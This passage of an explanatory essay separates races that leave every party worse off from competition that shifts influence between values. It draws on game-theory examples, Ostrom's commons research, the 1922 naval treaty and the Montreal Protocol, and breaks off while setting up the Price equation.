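# Races that every party loses and competition that selects among values

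## What separates a race everyone loses from competition that favours some values?

Competition can do harm in two ways, which writers on the subject often treat as one. It can leave all competitors in a situation that each likes less than another they could have reached together. It can also shift power from people who hold some values to people who hold others, even while everybody grows richer. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have analysed joint losses for decades. Shifts of power between values have had less attention, much of it from evolutionary theorists and from philosophers who write about the very long run.

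Suppose two neighbouring states of equal strength fear each other. When one buys missiles, the other does too. Ten years later the military balance is unchanged, and each government has spent a tenth of its revenue on weapons that sit in silos. Both would rather have kept small arsenals and built hospitals, but neither dared to stop alone.

Now suppose two equally rich communities live in one country, under courts that protect everyone's property. Members of one community save much of what they earn and invest it. Members of the other spend more on music, feasts and long holidays, because they think that is what money is for. Nobody steals or makes threats. Both communities get richer every decade, but the savers' wealth grows faster, and after some generations they own most of the land and most of the firms. The spenders are no poorer than before, but they have less influence over what the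 country does next.

The two states would gladly sign a treaty because it would help them both. It is much harder to think of a treaty that the savers would accept from the spenders, because the savers are getting what they want.

### Terms

A party's *values* are the things it wants for their own sake and anything it refuses to do whatever the gain. People also use the word for the customs by which a group survives and spreads, which can differ from values in the first sense. A rule such as "have many children" may express what a family cares about most, or it may be common only because families without it died out.

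*Competition* is harder to define. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who explicitly distinguished the two harms in a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025, listed its typical features instead of defining it. Some process searches over competitors or their strategies, either through deliberate planning or through random variation followed by selection. Something is scarce. There are agents, at least loosely speaking, on both sides, so two rocks that collide are not competing, even if the bigger one survives. Pure luck doesn't count either, as in the card game War, where the higher card wins and the players decide nothing. Carlsmith cares most about cases where having more influence now makes a party better placed to gain influence later.

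The savers and the spenders fit this description a little loosely, since neither community is trying to beat the other. The scarce thing is a share of land, wealth or influence over what happens, and one community's share can rise only if the other's falls.

A *Pareto improvement*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, each judging by its own values. A *lose-lose race* is competition that leads to an outcome every participant ranks, by its own values, below some available alternative. In symbols, let u_i(x) be how highly party i ranks the outcome x. Competition that leads to x is a lose-lose race if there is some available y such that u_i(y) > u_i(x) for every i. Carlsmith calls this a "negative sum dynamic", though the definition uses only each party's own ranking and doesn't require a sum across parties.

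*Selection on values* takes place when s_v, the share of all influence that belongs to holders of values v, rises or falls because of what those values lead them to do. If an earthquake ruins the spenders' half of the country, their share falls, but this isn't selection on values because their love of feasts didn't cause the loss. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that Bostrom (2004) mentions in *The Future of Human Evolution*, do seem to meet the definition. They oppose all birth control and see a large family as a sign of divine blessing. On figures that go back to a 1953 study, the average Hutterite woman had nine children, and Bostrom attributes the sect's expansion to this high birth rate.

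### The test

A competition is a lose-lose race, whatever else it may be, if every party, by its own values, prefers some available alternative. If even one party would reject every available alternative, the competition is not a lose-lose race, and any harm must have another source.

Judging whether every party loses a race requires first settling some other questions, including which alternatives count as available. An alternative counts only if the parties could bring it about together if they could rely on each other's promises, even if no party could reach it alone. A world in which two competing states each have twice as much land does not count. Without this limit, every competition would count as a race that everyone loses, because it is always possible to imagine an outcome that all the parties would prefer.

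Whether everyone loses a race also depends on who counts as a party. Suppose two bakers on one street cut their prices to win each other's customers. If the bakers are the only parties, this looks like a race that everyone loses, because both would earn more if they agreed to keep prices high. But their customers would then pay more for bread, so if they count as parties too, not everyone would prefer a return to high prices. It seems right to count the customers, since the outcome affects them directly and most people don't consider cheap bread a bad outcome.

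If competition changes the parties, we have to choose whether to judge the outcome by the values of the parties at the start or of whoever is left at the end. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the start, asking whether the world has come to differ greatly and lastingly from what the dominant actors would have chosen before the competition began. That convention is sensible for most purposes, but it can hide the fact that by the end there may be nobody left who would prefer the alternative.

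Competition can make every party lose, favour some values, do both, or do neither. The two properties are independent because they rest on different comparisons. To find a lose-lose race, one compares what happened with what could have happened. To find selection on values, one compares shares of influence at two dates and asks what changed them.

| | Influence stays put between values | Influence shifts because of values |
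|---|---|---|
| **Every party prefers an available alternative** | Arms race between equals | Race to colonise space |
| **At least one party prefers no available alternative** | Price competition between firms whose owners want the same things | Thrifty group outgrowing a group that spends, under secure property |

In the arms race, both states waste money and neither gains on the other, so neither state's values gain an advantage. The bakers are at the other extreme, since one of them may well go out of business. But if both wanted the same things from life, such as a decent income and a good school for their children, the closure moves money from one owner to the other without changing which values it serves.

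The colonisation race is both a race that everyone loses and a competition that favours some values. Several civilisations hurry to claim distant star systems and burn a large part of what they find to travel faster. All of them would prefer a slower pace with less waste, but those that mind the waste least will tend to get there first.

The thrifty group is the easiest combination to overlook because nothing in it looks like a failure. Suppose a family of spenders sells a field to a family of savers to pay for a wedding. Both families wanted the sale and neither would undo it, so economists would call it a Pareto improvement. The sale also moves land from people with one set of values to people with another. Enough such sales could transfer most of a country's land, even if both sides saw every sale as an improvement. Removing waste, fraud and regret would therefore not necessarily stop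 competition from selecting among values.

That does not make the result harmless. If the spenders care about what happens to the country after they are gone, they have reason to object, but their objection is one side of a disagreement with the savers.

### Sorting the examples in "Meditations on Moloch"

Much of the present vocabulary comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, whose essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) collected fourteen examples of what he called multipolar traps. In these situations, many actors each follow their own incentives with nobody in charge, and the result is bad. Alexander personified the pattern as Moloch, the god of child sacrifice, a figure he borrowed from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Carlsmith calls the essay a classic but complains that it does not adequately separate lose-lose races from competition that puts good values at a disadvantage.

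In Alexander's summary of the pattern, competitors striving for one thing get a chance to gain more of it by sacrificing some other value. Those who take the chance prosper, and those who refuse die out. In the end, he writes, everyone's relative standing is about the same as before and everyone's absolute standing is worse. "Everyone" must mean those who are left, because the relative standing of those who died out has changed as much as it possibly could. The part about dying out describes selection, and the part about equal standing and general loss describes a lose-lose race.

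The fish farms are a pure lose-lose race. *Metaphysical Demons in Organizational Theory*, a set of slides on Alexander's work, reproduces the numbers. A thousand farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter costs $300 a month, so each farm earns $700 when all the filters are running. An owner who switches his filter off earns $999 and reduces the others' earnings to $699. The others notice and do the same, and once all the filters are off, no farm makes a profit. Every owner wants money both before and after the race, so there is no other set of values for influence to move to.

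His arms races are also races that every party loses. He says large countries put between 5 and 30 percent of their budgets into defence, and all of them would do better in a world without armies. This holds as long as no state wants conquest for its own sake. The two-income trap is similar. Parents take second jobs to outbid each other for houses near good schools, and end up with the same houses and less time at home. Whether everyone loses again depends on who counts as a party, because the buyers lose but the people who sell the houses do well from the bidding.

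Later in the essay Alexander discusses the Quiverfull movement, Christians who believe that God wants them to have as many children as possible. The movement's writers calculate that a group that starts at two percent of the population and has eight children per couple, while everyone else has two, will make up half the population within three generations. The Quiverfull parents are doing what they believe in, so this is not a race that all sides regret. If the plan worked, it would be a clear case of selection on values. Alexander doubts that it works because, by the movement's own account, 80 percent of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate a couple with eight children passes the faith on to an average of 1.6 of them, fewer than the two needed to replace the parents. A value that leads people to have more children can therefore still become less common if too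 few of those children keep it.

Alexander's rats are harder to classify. He imagines rats on a rich island who make art until their numbers outrun the food. One sect gives up art to spend more time scrounging, fewer of its members die, and eventually no rat makes art. If the scroungers love art as much as the others and gave it up only to survive, every rat would welcome an enforceable limit on births, and the island is in a lose-lose race. If they never cared for art, the art lovers have lost to rats who do not miss it and would see no reason to make an agreement. Alexander says that the rats "gradually lose all values except sheer competition", which could fit either case, though the two need different remedies.

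Agriculture, an example in both Alexander's essay and Assadi's paper, does not fit neatly into either category. Farmers got more food from a given area than foragers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win the fights over land. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were also more malnourished and diseased, so it is plausible that most people would have voted against the change. But Assadi points out that Stone Age technology did not allow coordination on that scale, so on a strict reading no better alternative was available. It is also unclear whether competition selected among values. A band of foragers that took up farming to avoid being overrun changed how it lived, but may have gone on wanting everything it wanted before. Farming spread, but whether values spread with it depends on how many foragers converted and how many died, and on how farming affected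 what the converts' grandchildren wanted.

Carlsmith's complaint therefore seems justified. Alexander does divide his examples, but by how fierce the competition is. In the first ten, those who refuse to sacrifice a value die out. In the other four, some outside force such as social stigma limits competition, and the result is only waste. Some allowance is due, though, because he was trying to show how a system can produce results that nobody in it intends, and the two harms are alike in that respect.

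The meaning of "Moloch" has since drifted. In *Meditations on Mot*, a dialogue about the idea, a character called Allen suggests that much of its intuitive force comes from blatant coordination failures that nobody wants, which is the lose-lose sense. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a critical reply, also addresses this sense. It argues that the outlook improves if we assume people are 95 percent selfish, rather than the 100 percent Alexander seems to assume. A little kindness might well keep the filters running on the lake, but it would not help the art-loving rats in the version where their rivals do not care about art, and it might hurt them if it takes any resources. By contrast, a talk published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) uses "Moloch" for a world of many competing AI systems and asks how human values could survive in it, which is a question about selection.

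Bostrom described the worry about selection in 2004, before it had that name. He imagined a future population of uploads, minds that run on computers after a detailed scan of a brain. Some uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules that do it better. Others keep doing their own arithmetic and making their own decisions because they enjoy it. This makes them less efficient, and over time the first group outcompetes them.

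Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for any future that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. It covers changes in what actors prefer, changes in which actors dominate, and serious harm that actors do to one another, so it is broader than either a race everyone loses or competition that favours some values. But he also draws a distinction that helps separate the two. Competition may hold the world in a stable arrangement that lasts as long as the pressure lasts. States that end an arms race, for example, can go back to building hospitals. Or competition may change what the actors value, and then a later chance to stop competing and choose freely comes too late, because they will choose according to values that the competition produced. If the spenders' descendants have come to think like savers, they will not resume the feasts when the competition ends.

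### Labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued

People who worry that humans will not be able to compete may mean different things, which Carlsmith separates with an example. Parents hire a security guard to watch over their children while they sleep. The guard supplies the labour, the parents' love for their children is the value that directs it, and the children are what is valued. In most jobs today these three are closely linked, since workers labour on behalf of their own values, and much of what they value is their own and their families' welfare. But the three can be separate, since a guard can protect the children without loving them, and the parents can value the children even if the children cannot guard anything.

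People's values can remain competitive even when their labour does not. Carlsmith thinks that once AI systems can do human work and technology has developed as far as it can, human labour will be hopelessly uncompetitive in nearly every line of work. But he does not conclude that human values must also lose influence. He describes a future in which each person has a highly capable AI assistant that earns money, provides protection, and gives the person the proceeds to use as they like. The person could be useless as a worker and still benefit, as an old family with a good investment manager already does.

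Selection on values concerns the values that direct the labour. If the assistants of people who love music earn as much as the assistants of people who care only about growth, the music lovers keep up economically, even if they would be less employable themselves. If the music lovers fall behind because they keep telling their assistants to spend the proceeds on concerts, that is selection on values, and giving both groups better assistants would not close the gap.

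The fate of human labour can still decide the fate of human values, depending on who owns what when that labour stops being worth buying. Most people have no investment manager. They get their influence by selling their labour, and if nobody wants to buy it, they may lose the means to direct anything. Alexander gives the example of a coffee plantation owner who has to treat his workers tolerably because he needs them. Once a robot can pick coffee more cheaply, he no longer has that reason. Without wages, the former workers also matter little as customers. Carlsmith remarked that markets serve preferences in proportion to the money behind them, when a member of his audience suggested that competition might reward goodness.

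Carlsmith is also uneasy about the picture itself, which treats values as something one could take out of a human head and give to a separate machine to pursue. He calls this strange and problematic in a number of ways. People often find out what they care about by doing things, and someone who delegates all the doing may come to care about something else. He suspects that cleanly dividing goals from the power that pursues them is not quite right, but he adds that anyone who rejects this division owes an alternative that works, and he does not claim to have one.

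## How does competition leave every party worse off, and what remedies it?

Two states can both build missiles even though both would rather have built hospitals. A numerical example shows how sensible governments can reach this outcome.

Two powers, A and B, each hold 100 units of wealth. Arming costs 30. A power that arms against an unarmed rival seizes 40 from it, but if both arm, neither can seize anything. Each must decide without knowing the other's choice. The table lists A's result before B's.

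| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 100 / 100 | 60 / 110 |
| **A arms** | 110 / 60 | 70 / 70 |

If B restrains, A gets 100 by restraining too and 110 by arming. If B arms, A gets 60 by restraining and 70 by arming. Whatever B does, A gains 10 by arming, and B is in the same position. So both arm and get 70 each, when they could have had 100 by restraining.

Both powers end up worse off because each ignores the harm its decision does to the other. When A arms, A gains 10 and B loses 40, whether or not B has armed. The same is true in reverse when B arms. Once both have armed, each has gained 10 from its own decision and lost 40 from the other's, for a net loss of 30.

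Game theorists call a game with this order of payoffs a *prisoner's dilemma*, after a story about two suspects questioned in separate cells. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that the game gives players both offensive and defensive reasons not to cooperate. A power would arm for fear of ending up with 60. It would also arm in the hope of getting 110, even if it were certain that its rival would stay unarmed, so reassurance alone won't stop the race.

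Officials have sometimes written such rankings down. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if Russia alone did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be neither better nor worse off. The officer concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would.

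### Pastures and stag hunts

A shared resource can produce the same sort of loss even when no one attacks anyone else. In Garrett Hardin's 1968 example, herders graze their cattle on a pasture open to all. Each herder gets the whole value of an extra cow and bears only part of the damage to the grass, so the herders keep adding cows until the grass is gone.

Elinor Ostrom's Nobel lecture in economics, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), described a laboratory version of this problem. Eight people each received tokens that they could invest either at a fixed return or in a common pool. The pool's total yield depended on how many tokens went in, and each person's share was proportional to their investment, so an extra token earned part of its return at the expense of the others. Game theory predicted that each person would put in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, although the group would have earned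 considerably more with a total of 36. Over repeated rounds in which nobody could talk, the groups put in even more than 64.

The arms race and the pasture differ in who bears the damage. When A arms, the whole loss of 40 falls on B, who knows whom to blame. On Alexander's lake with its thousand fish farms, an owner who switches off his filter costs each neighbour only $1 a month. No neighbour loses enough to complain, and it may be hard to find out whose filter is off.

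Some races would end if the parties trusted each other. Suppose that fighting destroys half of what an attacker tries to take, so the victim still loses 40 but the attacker gains only 20. Arming alone now leaves a power with 90. It therefore prefers not to arm if it expects its rival not to (100 rather than 90), and prefers to arm if it expects its rival to arm (70 rather than 60). Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, or a stag hunt, after an example from Rousseau. Hunters all eat best if they trap a stag together, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. The hunt can still fail, as Jervis explains, because a hunter may suspect that another will impulsively chase a rabbit, and voicing that suspicion makes everyone more nervous.

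Whether a power does better by restraining depends on how much it trusts its rival to restrain. Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint then yields 100p + 60(1 − p) on average, and arming yields 90p + 70(1 − p). Restraint is at least as good when p is 0.5 or more. A government that thinks its rival is even slightly more likely to arm than to restrain will therefore arm, although both governments want the same thing.

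Jervis emphasizes how badly a state suffers if it trusts another and turns out to be wrong. If stronger borders cut the victim's loss from 40 to 32 and nothing else changes, a power should restrain itself whenever p is at least one in six. This is why some American analysts around 1960 thought both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. A country that can survive a surprise attack doesn't have to act on the first ambiguous warning.

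*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that such simple games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. Real governments choose how much to arm, and they watch each other and bargain as they do so. The numbers can't predict what any government will do, but they make it easier to see what each remedy changes.

### The remedies and the obstacles they remove

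*Repeated play* gives the parties a future to lose. Suppose the two powers of the first table face the same choice every year, and each cares about next year δ times as much as about this year, where δ lies between 0 and 1. Each restrains until the other arms, and from then on arms for ever. Game theorists call this strategy the *grim trigger*. A power that always restrains gets

100 + 100δ + 100δ² + … = 100/(1 − δ).

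A power that arms gets 110 this year and 70 in every later year, which comes to

110 + 70δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ), restraint is at least as good when 100 ≥ 110 − 40δ, so when

δ ≥ (110 − 100)/(110 − 70) = 0.25.

A power that cheats gains 10 once and then loses 30 a year, so even a fairly impatient government should resist. But while repetition makes restraint possible, it doesn't guarantee it. If δ = 0.5, two powers that play the grim trigger get a total of 200 each. If one always arms and the other plays the grim trigger, the first gets 180 and the second 130. If both always arm, they get 140 each. These payoffs have the same order as those in the stag hunt, so the powers still need to trust each other enough to begin with restraint. The remedy also fails if both know which year will be the last. They will arm in that year, which removes the reason to hold back in the year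 before, and so on back to the first year.

The grim trigger is an odd rule to follow, since one mistake ends cooperation for good. Ostrom and her co-workers found no group of resource users who behaved this way. In the example, a milder punishment works almost as well. If both powers arm for just one year after a violation and then return to restraint, the cheat gains 10 and loses 30 a year later. To deter cheating, the weight on the next year then has to be at least a third, instead of a quarter under the grim trigger.

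A threat to punish cheating is useless if nobody notices the cheating, and *verification* addresses that. Suppose a power cares about each year 90 percent as much as about the year before it. If it can hide its weapons for n years, it gains 10 a year during that time and loses 30 a year afterwards. Cheating brings no net gain as long as 0.9ⁿ is at least 0.25, which holds for up to 13 years. Inspectors can take that long only because secret arming gains so little in this example. If a few hidden years let the cheater disarm its rival completely, they would have to find the weapons much sooner. Jervis also recommends splitting a large bargain into a series of small ones. Each side can then check that the other has completed one step before taking the next, and has little to lose if the other side cheats.

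*Binding commitment* takes away the option to cheat. It helps when a party means to keep its word but cannot prove that it will, or that its successors will. Jervis observes that in a prisoner's dilemma each side would give up its ability to defect if the other did the same. People within one country can do this by signing a contract that the courts will enforce, but states have no court above them and have to rely on acts that are slow to undo. Scrapping a battleship is a stronger commitment than promising not to use it, because a new one takes years to build.

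*Penalties* remove the profit from cheating. In the first table, arming always gains a power 10, so any fine above 10 is enough. With a fine of 15, arming alone brings 95 instead of 110, and arming against an armed rival brings 55 instead of 70. Both powers therefore show restraint, and neither pays the fine.

*Side payments* are for cases in which a plain agreement would leave one party worse off than the race. Suppose A is so much better at war that it takes 35 from B even when both have armed. The race then leaves A with 105 and B with 35, so A has no reason to accept the 100 it would have if neither armed. But B could pay A 20 a year to stay unarmed, which would leave A with 120 and B with 80. Both prefer that to the race, so this too is a race that every party loses. B may well resent the arrangement, which looks a lot like tribute, and paying it could encourage A or others to threaten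 more.

*Contracts that bind only if enough others join* remove the fear of being the only one to make a sacrifice. On the lake, an owner who runs the only filter pays $300 to save himself $1. Suppose he instead signs a contract to run his filter once 600 owners have signed. If fewer sign, he loses nothing. If exactly 600 sign, each signer earns $300 a month, compared with nothing when nobody runs a filter.

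But the 400 owners who stay out earn $600, so a threshold of 600 protects those who join without giving the rest a reason to follow. A threshold of 1,000 would give every owner a reason to join, because each would know that the plan fails if he refuses, though it would also let any owner hold out for a bribe.

*Local self-government*, Ostrom's main subject, removes the need for an outside ruler. She objected to treating herders who share a pasture like prisoners whom the police keep apart, because herders can talk to each other and change their own rules. Her group screened more than 500 case studies and recorded the same facts about a small set of them, including 44 groups of inshore fishers. The government managed none of their fisheries, but 33 of the groups had informal rules about who could fish where and how much they could take. The other 11 had no organisation.

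Ostrom first looked for specific rules that led to success but gave up because what worked varied too much from place to place. She found regularities only at a more general level. In fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that lasted, it was clear who had a right to use the resource. Most users had a say in the rules, and the people who watched for violations were users or answered to them. Penalties started very low and rose for repeat offenders, and there was a cheap, quick way to settle disputes. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies that bear on these principles in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010) and found the principles well supported.

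In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he can feed through the winter. The villagers send the cows up all at once and count them on arrival to work out each household's share of the cheese. Since they need this count anyway, they also use it to check that everyone has followed the rule.

Talking also seems to matter more than theory predicts. In laboratory experiments, Ostrom's group let people discuss their plans face to face before deciding privately at their terminals. Ostrom reports that overuse fell and joint earnings rose, even though nobody could enforce a promise and theory therefore predicted that talking would make no difference. She doesn't claim that people always manage this, since users who don't know each other and can't communicate well behave much as the pessimistic models predict.

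### Battleships and cruisers

In February 1922, at a conference in Washington, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their navies. They wanted to stop a race to build battleships and battlecruisers, known as capital ships, which were the largest and most expensive warships of the time. They set a ratio of 5:5:3 for the three biggest navies, those of the United States, Britain and Japan.

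According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japanese moderates feared what a race would cost their economy. The head of the delegation, Naval Minister Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that the Americans would have to shrink a fleet that threatened Japan. He could therefore prefer a treaty that gave Japan the smaller number, which it accepted, to an unlimited race.

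The delegates also limited aircraft carriers. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, gives the totals as 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan, with no carrier above 27,000 tons. As an exception, the official text, in the treaty archive of Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1924), allowed each power to build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons within its total, and to use hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap.

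The delegates quarrelled so much over smaller warships that they dropped any cap on numbers or total tonnage. They agreed only that such a ship should not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches. Navies soon treated this upper limit as the standard design, which became known as the "treaty cruiser". British planners thought the empire needed seventy cruisers, but Britain could not afford that many at the new size. Weapons and Warfare, another history blog, describes how this drove the British to seek lower limits at conferences in Geneva in 1927 and London in 1930. At the London conference, the United States, Britain and Japan extended the limits to cruisers and destroyers.

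The treaty restrained the ships it covered, but some of the competition moved to ships it didn't cover. The parties still gained if the cruisers cost less than the battleships they would otherwise have built, which seems likely. They managed to limit capital ships, but their talks on armies and air forces failed. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain that ordinary espionage was enough to count battleships, while limits on all arms would have required inspectors. France insisted on inspections because otherwise it could not be sure that Germany stayed weaker. Britain resisted them because inspectors would have seen the weak points in its forces.

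By 1936 Japan was leaving the system. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that limited battleship guns to 14 inches, with a clause that raised the limit to 16 inches if any party to the 1922 treaty stayed out. Japan did, and the limit rose. The clause had let the three signers agree to smaller guns without risking being the only ones who had them.

### Fridges and the ozone layer

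The ozone layer shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers once put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans, and these chemicals destroy the ozone layer wherever they escape. Like the owners on the lake, each country got the full benefit of its own cheap refrigerators but bore only a small part of the harm.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it entered into force in January 1989, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). It was a conditional contract that could take effect only once at least eleven parties, together accounting for at least two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. It originally aimed to halve the production and consumption of five CFCs and to freeze those of three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. The parties have since tightened the schedule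 and added other substances several times.

They also gave outsiders a reason to join. Net Zero Compare, a website on environmental rules, lists restrictions on trade with non-parties among the Protocol's measures. On the lake, the owners who stay out do better than the signers. A country that stayed out of the Protocol could keep making CFCs, but it would have fewer countries to trade them with as more joined, so staying out would become less attractive.

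Poorer countries objected on different grounds, because they had done little of the damage and needed refrigerators more than most. Restrictions might have forced some of them to join, but richer countries also offered to pay. In 1991 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries meet their obligations with money for projects, technical advice and training. The payments continue, and in May 2026 TEAP, a United Nations panel, published its *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), which covers 2027 to 2029.

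The results are unusually good. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that developing countries have completely phased out CFCs, halons and three other ozone-depleting chemicals. The Fund expects them to eliminate hydrochlorofluorocarbons, substitutes that deplete less ozone, by 2030. Wikipedia's article *Montreal Protocol* cites projections that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

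The treaty succeeded partly because industry found workable substitutes, which made the sacrifice much smaller than giving up refrigeration or an army. Monitoring is still patchy. In *Montreal Protocol Time to go further* (2024), the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, complained of gaps in the network that measures these gases in the air and called for stronger action against illegal production. The parties responded in 2025 with a decision, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), that included $100,000 in the 2026 budget for steps towards new monitoring sites, a small sum for a worldwide treaty.

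### Why agreements fail

If fighting and arming waste resources, the parties should be able to agree on the likely result and share what they save. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that rational states would all prefer to a costly war. Fearon argued that they fail to reach it because they have reason to misrepresent what they know about their own strength and resolve, and because they sometimes cannot commit to keeping a bargain. Arming raises the same puzzle and is far more common than war. Coe and Vaynman put world military spending at 2.2 percent of world output in 2016.

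*Hidden cheating* is the obvious explanation, and they give it an exact form. One state could secretly arm at a cost k, with a chance λ of success in each period. If it hasn't succeeded yet, the other side detects the attempt with probability τ. Success cannot stay hidden, so the total chance of exposure is λ + τ(1 − λ). Let S be what the deal saves the two sides together, W what the cheat could get in a conflict once it was armed, and V what it would get if the deal collapsed. The two sides can make a deal that holds if

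δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

The left side is the largest reward the cheat could lose, weighted by the chance of exposure, and the right side is what it can expect to gain from trying. Better detection raises the left side. Coe and Vaynman prove that enough inspectors would therefore solve the problem, as long as inspections had no effect on who would win a war.

Inspecting a base for forbidden missiles also shows the inspectors how to attack it. An arms agreement therefore needs enough openness to expose cheating and enough secrecy to keep the inspected side safe, and sometimes no level of openness does both. Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it did so because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned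 to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the invasion of 2003.

Inspections can also stop when relations worsen. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* reports that, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the transparency process of New START, a nuclear treaty with the United States.

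*Shifts of power* can break a deal even when all sides have complete information. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in preventive wars, in surprise attacks that exploit a first-strike advantage, and in disputes over things that affect later bargaining. In each, a large and rapid change in relative power can lead to war because the side about to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength, so the other side may prefer to fight while it still can.

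Changing the arms-race numbers has a similar effect. Suppose a new weapon lets an armed power seize 80 from an unarmed one instead of 40. A power that arms alone now gets 150, and the weight each power must put on the next year rises from 0.25 to (150 − 100)/(150 − 70) = 0.625. If the victim could never rearm, the threat of later punishment would disappear, and even a very patient power might be tempted to arm.

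*Large numbers* make most of the remedies harder to use. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, a study of how states cooperate without a government above them, stresses "recognition and control capabilities". To answer cooperation with cooperation, parties must be able to tell who has cooperated and who has defected. Two powers can watch each other, and if one arms, the other's response affects only the offender. On the lake, an owner who switches off his filter in protest hurts 998 people who did nothing wrong. The Montreal Protocol has well over a hundred parties and still works, probably because trade restrictions can target a country that stays outside. Many of the groups Ostrom studied solved the same problem by deciding who could use the resource and giving repeat offenders stiffer penalties.

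Despite these difficulties, Carlsmith considers lose-lose races the easier problem, because nobody wants them. He admits that coordination is hard in practice, but he hopes that better technology will make it much easier. The parties may distrust each other and argue over who pays, but they all want the race to end. Treaties, inspections, payments and agreed penalties depend on that shared desire, though an outside authority could impose a penalty on a party that didn't want it.

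In repeated play, the threat to go back to arming works only because both powers prefer the 100 from mutual restraint to the 70 from the race. If one of them preferred the race, perhaps because it wanted conquest for its own sake, going back to the race would not punish it. The weight it would have to put on the next year to hold back would be greater than 1, so no amount of patience would keep it from arming.

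## How does competition shift power between values?

Power can also move between values without weapons. In the country of savers and spenders, courts protect everyone's property. Suppose both groups live on their wages and earn 3 percent a year on what they own. The savers reinvest the whole return. The spenders spend a third of it on music and feasts, so their wealth grows at 2 percent.

If the savers' wealth grows at a rate g₁ and the spenders' at g₂, each year multiplies the ratio of savers' wealth to spenders' wealth by (1 + g₁)/(1 + g₂). After t years the ratio is

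starting ratio × [(1 + g₁)/(1 + g₂)]ᵗ.

Suppose the savers start with 1 percent of all wealth, a ratio of 1 to 99. They hold half of all wealth when (1.03/1.02)ᵗ = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln(1.03/1.02), or about 471 years.

| Year | Savers' share of all wealth | Spenders' wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 100 | 2.6% | 7 times |
| 200 | 6.6% | 52 times |
| 300 | 16% | 380 times |
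| 471 | 50% | 11,000 times |
| 942 | 99% | 126 million times |

Nobody gets poorer along the way. By the time the savers draw level, the spenders are about 11,000 times as rich as they were at the start and spend 11,000 times as much on feasts, but they own only half of the country, down from almost all of it. The shift is hard to notice at first because the savers' share grows by less than two percentage points in the first century. It grows by about 24 points in the century around the point where they draw level.

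How much this should bother the spenders depends on what they want. They have more feasts than ever, but if they want the old forest outside the capital to stay standing, they may have to outbid people who now own as much as they do.

Growth at these rates can't last forever. Bostrom notes that even if we colonised space in all directions at the speed of light, our resources would grow only as a power of time, which is eventually slower than any steady percentage rate. Once total wealth stops growing, a group with a falling share also owns less each year.

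### Extinction and a shrinking share

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which one kind of agent can outcompete another. He is concerned about what he calls *eudaemonic agents*, which stay conscious and keep up activities worth having for their own sake. In the first sense, rivals may gradually acquire everything the eudaemonic agents own, until the eudaemonic agents run out of resources and die. In the second, the eudaemonic agents may live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps shrinking.

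He considers even the shrinking share a disaster, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents would have put to better use. But later in the paper he says the goal is to maximise the total resources of eudaemonic agents. By that standard, rivals who reduce the eudaemonic share could still do good on balance if eudaemonic agents ended up with more resources in total.

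The two remarks are consistent once we consider where the rivals' wealth comes from. The savers create their own wealth, so the spenders have no less than they would have had alone. If the rivals instead claim stars that eudaemonic agents would otherwise have reached, those agents lose each star the rivals take. Courts that protect existing property don't prevent this, since nobody owns the stars yet. Bostrom also doubts that eudaemonic agents could defend their property forever against rivals who keep getting stronger, so they may still go extinct as their share shrinks.

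### Replacement and conversion

The spenders' share can also fall because their children decide that feasts are a waste of money. We can distinguish this from slow growth using an equation from evolutionary theory that George Price published in 1970.

Number the owners of wealth 1, 2, 3 and so on, and treat wealth as influence. Let q_i be owner i's share of all wealth, and let z_i be 1 if owner i loves feasts and 0 if not. The average of z, weighted by wealth, is then s_v, the share of influence that belongs to people who love feasts. A generation later, let w_i be the factor by which owner i's share has grown or shrunk in the hands of the heirs, and let Δz_i be the difference between the heirs' average z and the owner's. Then

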